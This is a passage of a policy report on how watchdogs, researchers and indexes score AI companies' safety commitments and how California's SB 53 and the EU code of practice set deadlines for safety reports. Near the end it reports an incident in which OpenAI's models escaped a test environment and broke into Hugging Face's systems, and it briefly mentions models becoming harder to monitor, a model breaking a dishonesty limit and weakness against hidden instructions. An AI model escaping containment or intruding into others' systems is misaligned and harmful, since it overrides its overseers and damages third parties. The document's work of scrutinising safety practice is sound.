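The grades reflect more than whether a company was late, and at least four of the ten companies that fell short avoided an F. The group also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, which helps explain why none scored above a B-. The tracker's creator advised readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them one opinionated view of the written commitments and, where there was evidence, of how companies carried them out.

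METR keeps a simpler record, an index of published frameworks with the dates they were published and last updated. In early 2025 it listed Meta's framework and xAI's draft among the published policies, while The Midas Project counted both companies as having fallen short. Both were correct by their own criteria. xAI, for example, had published a document but left most of its limits blank.

A tracker is more useful if someone later checks the same promise again. In February 2025 The Midas Project listed the French company Mistral among those that had fallen short. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Mistral still had no published safety framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. If its report is right, Mistral was by then at least 478 days late, compared with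 the 102 days by which xAI overran its own deadline. The same goes for the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu.

The Midas Project has itself checked back on some promises. It noticed when xAI's deadline passed in May 2025, and it followed up with Google about Deep Think. It also runs Watchtower, a site that tracks changes to companies' published policies.

AI Lab Watch had a broader scope but depended on one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who rated companies' safety practices. He also ran a second site, AI Safety Claims, where he examined companies' arguments that their models were safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated both sites in September 2025, so neither covers the Deep Think update, Muse Spark or the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause.

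### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored a different group of sixteen companies. Seven signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI never signed, so the study does not cover it.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found one of its own documents showing it had done what the passage describes, and 0 otherwise. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they considered it fairer to let each company control its score by deciding what to publish.

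Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, though about half of the final answers were "yes", and two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vaguely worded commitments. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to "empower" its safety team.

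OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

Only one of the eight commitments covers safety reports, so a company's overall score is a poor guide to them. Wang and colleagues divided that commitment into seven indicators, including whether a company reports its safety evaluations, its model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Anthropic met all seven. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, met five and ranked behind Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia. It lost points for not describing its model's limitations or suitable uses.

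Companies could earn some points without doing any work. Anthropic received four points for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, although it had no models that generate either. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80% to 77%.

The study also contains an error that changes one of its main findings. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is 17% in the summary but 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which is among eleven companies with a score of zero in the text but has full marks in the table. The researchers probably revised its score without correcting the text. The error does not affect the figures on safety reports. It was easy to spot only because the researchers had published every individual score.

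#### What the study shows about timing

Wang and colleagues used evidence published by 31 December 2024 and did not score companies on when each document appeared. A company that published a safety report three months after launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o that year, would score the same as one that published on launch day. A report due in January 2025 would be scored the same as one the company never intended to write.

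Scoring a developer only once can miss a delay. Google failed only one reporting indicator, the publication of adversarial test results. It published those results for Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the technical report of June 2025. Scoring Google again after that would probably have given it the point without recording the delay.

The study helps clarify which releases the commitments cover. The July 2023 text, whose signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, refers to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. These companies could not justify a missing report by pointing to a rival's stronger model, but they could still omit reports on models weaker than their own best.

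Wang and colleagues conclude that the White House should have included a way to check on the companies. They suggest, for example, that a company publish a report six months after making a commitment on what it has done about each part. They praise Anthropic's web page, which lists its commitments and its actions on each, as a model for other companies, but they do not accept such accounts as proof.

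### The quality of a policy and compliance with it

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage the risks of AI, scored only the companies' policies. The scores don't measure whether companies followed those policies, because a company can break a strict policy or have one so vague that it would be almost impossible to break.

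Researchers scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who makes the decisions. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

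Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits.

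Stelling and colleagues also identified habits that make deferrals hard to challenge. Companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, as xAI did with its list of steps for cyberattacks. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. Some companies also weakened their commitments from one version to the next without clear justification. The researchers point out that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

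These scores do not show whether companies follow their policies. The researchers warn that written commitments may not match practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. By that measure, xAI's numerical limit on dishonest answers was a strength, even though xAI had broken it with Grok Code Fast 1. Stein-Perlman found that breach by comparing the policy with the model's safety report.

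Compliance is harder to score because it has to be checked release by release, and a vague policy contains little that can be checked. A company that writes "as appropriate" where another writes "below 50%" would score lower on policy quality, but no one could easily catch it breaking the rule. Someone who looked only at violations would think the vaguer company was more reliable.

### The AI Safety Index

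The Future of Life Institute tries to judge both the policies and the conduct of AI companies in an index it publishes twice a year. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, test results, press reports and a 35-question survey they had sent to the companies on 20 April.

Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew best. The institute did not tell them how much weight to give each indicator. It averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. It kept the individual grades confidential, so readers can see that Meta received a D+ for risk assessment but not whether the experts agreed on that grade.

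Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Letter grades can make small differences in score look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with 2.28 points, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one passage.

#### The indicators on reporting

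None of the 37 indicators measures how soon after a release a company published its safety report, so a company could publish every report two months late and still do well in the area called "information sharing." The ten indicators in that area include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, has signed the Seoul commitments, has answered the institute's own survey, and has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe.

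The institute recorded that the released versions of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark were the ones that went through the last round of dangerous capability evaluations. Google had modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round, but had described the changes. The institute also summarised Meta's finding that Muse Spark was "high risk" without safeguards, but did not mention in that entry that Meta's report was dated 20 days after the launch.

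In the survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", a delay that outsiders could hardly have found by themselves. The institute wrote that no other company had explained how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may do the same or worse. The reviewers responded to OpenAI's disclosure by recommending that it examine such risks earlier, but they had less to criticise at companies that disclosed nothing.

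#### Following promises from one edition to the next

The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition to show how companies change. In the July edition, it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On this evidence, Anthropic's February policy change was part of a wider movement that a reader of any single framework would have missed.

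Even an index published twice a year can be out of date on the day it comes out. Among their few compliments to xAI, the reviewers praised its "useful threat modeling and risk-identification thresholds". xAI deleted both of its numerical thresholds on 30 June, after the institute had finished collecting evidence. The institute also assessed xAI on Grok 4.1 rather than Grok 4.20, which had done badly against hidden instructions, although the safety report for Grok 4.20 was already eight weeks old when the collection ended. The timing hurt Meta, whose better results for Muse Spark 1.1 came too late to count.

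### How critics find a gap

Outside trackers and critics made most of the individual discoveries by reading documents patiently. Comparing two versions of a document can reveal that a promise has disappeared, such as Google's promise of regular reports on dangerous capabilities, but only if someone has kept the older version. Wang and colleagues complain that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers deep.

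Archived copies also help establish dates, since the date on a company's current version may be that of a revision. A dated copy of a document in an internet archive can prove that it existed by that date. An archived page without the document is weaker evidence that it hadn't been published, since the company may have posted it at another address.

Written questions can fill gaps in public documents, but the first answer is often incomplete. Google mentioned its additional tests of Deep Think only after The Midas Project wrote again. Similarly, Fortune got an answer about government tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the British lawmakers' open letter. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done about each commitment a year after they signed, and all except Inflection replied.

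Journalists can also speak to employees. Without the Washington Post's sources, the public might never have learned that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in a week. Researchers who rely on what companies choose to disclose, as Wang and colleagues do, cannot find such things. The Future of Life Institute does use press reports, and it credits investigative journalists with revealing practices that companies had kept private.

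Individual analysts often do the first close reading. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post on the Seoul text, complained that public debate went no further than which companies had a plan, and that people paid "almost no attention" to what safety frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. Bloggers and campaigners have since done much of this checking. Mowshowitz reviews the safety reports of one model after another, so he can notice when an old complaint still applies to a new model. PauseAI compiled a timeline of Google's statements on Gemini 2.5 Pro and based its complaint to the company on it.

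Outside trackers and critics work quickly and need nobody's permission, but their judgements are personal, they usually have no editor, and some of them campaign for stricter rules. Their best work is easy to verify because it shows how two public documents differ.

### Disagreements between the scores

The table shows how four large companies did in two of the studies. The White House scores use evidence up to the end of 2024, and the index uses evidence up to June 2026. For Google, the index covers Google DeepMind.

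| Company | White House commitments, all | White House commitments, public reporting | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 71% | C | B- |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 86% | C | B- |
| Meta | 66.7% | 71% | D+ | D+ |

Anthropic scored 80% in a study by Wang and colleagues, a C+ in another study, and 34% for its safety framework from Stelling and colleagues. The company could accurately cite the 80% and its critics the 34%, because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions undermined it. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Stelling and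 colleagues, by contrast, compared young companies with the nuclear industry.

The studies agree that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do better than Meta, but the studies are not entirely independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and the evidence SaferAI collected, though the institute's own reviewers did the scoring. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and added the later publications itself. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers might well have missed it too.

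This sharing saves work in a field with few people, but it also means that other projects are affected when a site like AI Lab Watch stops. Critics may have to wait months before they can check whether a company has kept a promise, and someone has to remember to do it. Meanwhile, new releases give them other things to examine.

### Unpublished tests and the companies' objections

Outsiders can examine only the promises a company has made in public. If OpenAI's managers set a private date for finishing the persuasion tests and missed it, no tracker would show it. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little.

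Critics can easily confuse a test that a company didn't report with one it didn't run. In the dispute over Grok 4, for example, the missing safety report at launch did not prove that xAI had skipped testing. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. They note that a company may have good reasons for silence, such as protecting its security measures or the confidentiality of information it shares with a government. A careful critic would write that the company has not shown that it ran a test, and ask for the test's date.

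Some companies dispute the standards themselves. Mistral objected to the July index in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It publishes its models' weights, so customers can run and modify the models themselves, and it said they can add whatever safety controls they need. It argued that the institute's approach penalises this openness, and that it would be riskier to let a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. This argument has some force where the index rewards protections that only work when the developer runs the model, but it does not account for Mistral's lack of a published safety framework, which the company had promised in Seoul regardless of how it distributes its models.

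The institute warned its reviewers that Chinese companies work under binding national rules and may have less reason to make voluntary promises. That could excuse DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, more easily than Z.ai, which did.

Axios also drew attention to the people behind the index. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share that concern. The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Their views probably matter most on open-ended questions, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling very advanced AI, and least on factual ones, such as whether it has published a framework.

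Companies seem to care about the result. Five of the nine answered the latest survey, whereas almost none had been interested at first, according to the institute's chair, Max Tegmark. He told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, although he has an interest in saying so. xAI, which had taken part before, did not answer this time. Its overall grade fell from a D to an F, perhaps partly because answering the survey is one of the indicators.

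### Why the scores do not capture lag

None of these scores measures how many days passed between a model's release and its safety report. To measure that lag, a tracker would need three dates for every model: when the public first got access, including any preview; when the first version of the report appeared; and when the company ran its tests. The date of first access is usually in the news. Finding the report's original date often requires an archived copy, and companies rarely publish their testing dates.

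Even in a fairly simple case such as Muse Spark, the date on the report may be the date of a revision, and Meta has not disclosed when the first users got access to early versions. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by keeping every dated version of a safety report online and stating when they ran each test and on which version of the model.

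## Legal deadlines for safety reports

Trackers that point out a missing safety report cannot order the company to publish it, but governments have begun to set deadlines. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by the day they release a frontier model. Developers that offer their models in the European Union report to the European Commission's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026.

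### What California requires on release day

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 into law on 29 September 2025. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

Every frontier developer has to state basic facts, such as the model's release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise:

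- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- anything else it did to follow the framework for this model.

An ordinary system card or model card is enough if it contains all this.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can therefore comply on launch day and publish its results on sycophancy or political bias months later.

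SB 53 addresses unpublished results more directly than unfinished tests. It does not list required tests, so a developer has to summarise only the assessments it carried out under its own framework. If a test is still running on launch day, the release is lawful unless the framework required the developer to finish the test first. A developer also does not have to give the dates of its tests.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 draft of the law required a developer to publish the results themselves and to state the "time and extent" of the access it gave outside testers before release. Readers would always have learned of a testing window as short as Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra, but under the signed law that depends on how much detail the developer puts into its summary.

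The law also removes some of the discretion that OpenAI used when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training, however intelligent the model is compared with the developer's others. But developers usually keep this figure secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and consider how easily outsiders could verify whether a model meets them.

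### Previews, betas and updates

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It contains no rule about previews, betas or general availability, so labeling a model "experimental" does not postpone the deadline. If the law had been in force in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been large enough to be covered, Google could not have relied on that label to delay its report.

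The one exception is that giving a third party access to a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. This clearly covers testers such as METR. It is less clear how it applies to a public beta, where people use the model for their own work while the developer studies their feedback. The word "primary" suggests that collecting feedback on the side is not enough, but the law leaves open whether the developer's purpose or the users' purpose counts.

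Developers have more discretion over reporting when they update a model, because the law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. A company that sets a high threshold will have to produce fewer reports, as long as it follows its own criteria.

### How the law would apply to Grok 4.20

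xAI opened Grok 4.20 to users of its apps as a beta in February 2026, and dated the model card 7 April. SB 53 was in force throughout. These dates alone do not show that xAI broke the law, because the answer depends on several other facts:

- **Computing power.** If xAI used 10^26 operations or fewer to train the model, the law does not cover it.
- **Revenue.** If xAI and its affiliates earned $500 million or less in 2025, it owed only the basic report, and SB 53 sets no penalty for missing it. Affiliates include companies under common control, so the revenue of other companies may count.
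- **Novelty.** Grok 4.20 must have been a new model, or a substantially modified one by the criteria in the framework that xAI had in force that February.
- **The purpose of the beta.** xAI owed nothing in February if it opened the beta mainly to develop or evaluate the model.
- **Other documents.** xAI may have published the required information somewhere else before the card.

The beta's purpose is probably the hardest of these to settle. In its April card, xAI described the model as publicly available through its website and mobile apps, which sounds like ordinary use. But if xAI kept changing the model during those weeks in response to user reports, it could argue that the beta was mainly for testing. A court would need to see how xAI presented the beta to users in February and what it did with their feedback.

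The law requires only summaries, so Meta's April 2026 launch post for Muse Spark could in principle be sufficient if it contained every required item.

### Penalties and confidential reports

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it makes a materially false statement about its risks, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so watchdog groups and customers can't take a developer to court under these provisions. The law doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation. If it isn't, a report two months late carries the same maximum penalty as one a day late.

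Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Gallagher argues that $1 million will hardly deter companies of this size, citing reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public court case might still worry a developer more than the penalty.

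The public does not see everything that developers must report. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to the analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules. OpenAI's late outside testing of one model, which it disclosed in a voluntary survey, concerns this internal-use stage.

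The law gives some protection to employees who know of an unfinished test. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the most serious risks for telling the Attorney General that it has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has.

### Europe's report to a regulator

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for the most advanced models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how to meet them. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to give the AI Office a "Model Report" for each of the most advanced models by the time they place the model on the market.

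The Model Report is more detailed than most published safety reports. It contains:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding large-scale risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- a description of each version on the market and how its safeguards differ;
- available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality;
- a detailed justification for why the remaining risks are acceptable.

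A regulator could use these details to find gaps that outsiders can only suspect, such as a report on a different version from the one the public is using.

A developer may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, how the developer reached its decision, and any new developments that change the wider picture of risk.

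The extra time is only for the paperwork. A separate provision requires the developer to complete its full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, so it can't use the 15 days to finish a dangerous capability evaluation on which its decision depends. The 20 days between Muse Spark's launch and the date on its report included 14 business days, just inside such a limit. Grok 4's 42 days included about 30 business days.

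The code's rules on updates would have mattered in the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think. A developer must revise its report if it has reason to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The code's examples include further training, new tools and an "increase in inference compute", the computing power a model uses to answer, which a mode like Deep Think depends on. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the revised report before it offers the changed model. Google could still argue that the February update had not materially undermined its justification. The framework it published in April 2026 contains almost the same condition.

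A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

| | California (SB 53) | EU (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | At or before deployment | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Permitted delay | None | 15 business days, with an interim report |
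| Changed model | New report if "substantially modified", by the developer's own criteria | New report if the change undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

At a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million.

#### What the public gets

The code requires a developer to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It sets no deadline for the summary, and doesn't require one at all if the model is as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. A company could therefore deliver its report to the AI Office on launch day and show European users nothing for months.

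Confidential reporting lets a developer tell a regulator how its biological safeguards work without publishing details that would help people get around them, a concern Meta raised about Muse Spark. But outside experts can't check a confidential report for mistakes, and trackers can't measure its lag or learn whether the developer asked for extra time. Confidentiality also makes a developer's public silence harder to interpret. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Mistral among the signatories, and although the company has no published safety framework, it might have given one to the AI Office.

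### Who signed, and how the EU enforces the rules

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI signed the EU code of practice and Meta declined, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. xAI joined only the safety chapter, which contains the Model Report. Meta had said that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

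Meta still has to obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other means. It cannot simply rely on the code's 15-day allowance and has to persuade the AI Office that its own arrangements are adequate. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, but Samwald and colleagues note in the code that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

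Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply.

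The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

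In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These requests do not show whether any developer delivered a Model Report late.

Outsiders also have few ways to start a case in Europe. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. A business that builds a product on such a model can complain about the provider, and insiders can report anonymously. A campaign group such as PauseAI fits neither description, though it could still write to the AI Office.

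### GPT-5.3-Codex and the duty to follow one's own framework

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked only criticism. SB 53 then legally required large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about a month after the law took effect, and The Midas Project complained that the company had not put in place all the safeguards its framework required.

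According to Gallagher, OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous, but this convinced neither Mowshowitz nor Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. She adds that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. The Attorney General can go to court afterwards, when people are already using the model.

A court would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote for its own use. Good faith might give OpenAI only limited protection. SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. A judge could still consider good faith when deciding how severe the violation was.

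The duty also gives developers an incentive to promise less in their frameworks. If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's limit on dishonest answers would have exposed it to a penalty, provided that the model was large enough for the law to cover. xAI deleted the limit in June 2026, which removed that exposure for later models. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not prevent it from weakening a promise.

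According to Gallagher, Anthropic dealt with the problem by writing two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She describes this framework as much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which kept the detailed promises. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If Anthropic's legal duty covers only the framework, the company could drop its pause pledge in February 2026 without any consequence under California law.

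### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different matter, a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said at the time of the subpoena that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

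Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

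CBS News and the Associated Press don't mention SB 53 in their accounts of the suit, though Bonta may also rely on it. The allegations they describe concern how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, not whether it published a report on time. The suit could still affect developers that defer safety work, because Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. If a court agrees that breaking a safety promise can be an unfair or fraudulent business practice, companies could face claims over promises that SB 53 doesn't cover. The court could also order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's penalties section provides only for monetary penalties.

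### Who should write the standards

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so another state will be able to hold developers to their own frameworks. Illinois will go further by requiring audits from 2028. In July 2025, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits of whether developers follow their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing profession time to grow, but the signed law does not require them.

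The committee called SB 53 a "light-touch" bill. It followed a stricter one, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that regulation has to rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, similarly thinks that prescribing so little is arguably a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

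The honesty test MASK supports his view. If a legislature had written xAI's 50% limit on MASK into law in 2025, it would have needed to pass a new law to replace that poor measure.

Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should not write technical standards, but objects that the companies now write them instead. She thinks audits alone won't solve this, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had passed. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, a group of organisations and researchers raises the related concern that the most demanding EU duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

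Gallagher's model is financial accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out the methods. Either system could revise a weak test without waiting for a legislature, but neither exists for AI. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, so Congress could remove California's deadline before any court has interpreted it.

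The argument for flexibility is strongest for capability thresholds and test methods, which experts still dispute. It is much weaker for reporting, because a developer already knows when it ran each test, which version it used and what was unfinished at launch. Lawmakers could require it to publish those facts without prescribing test methods.
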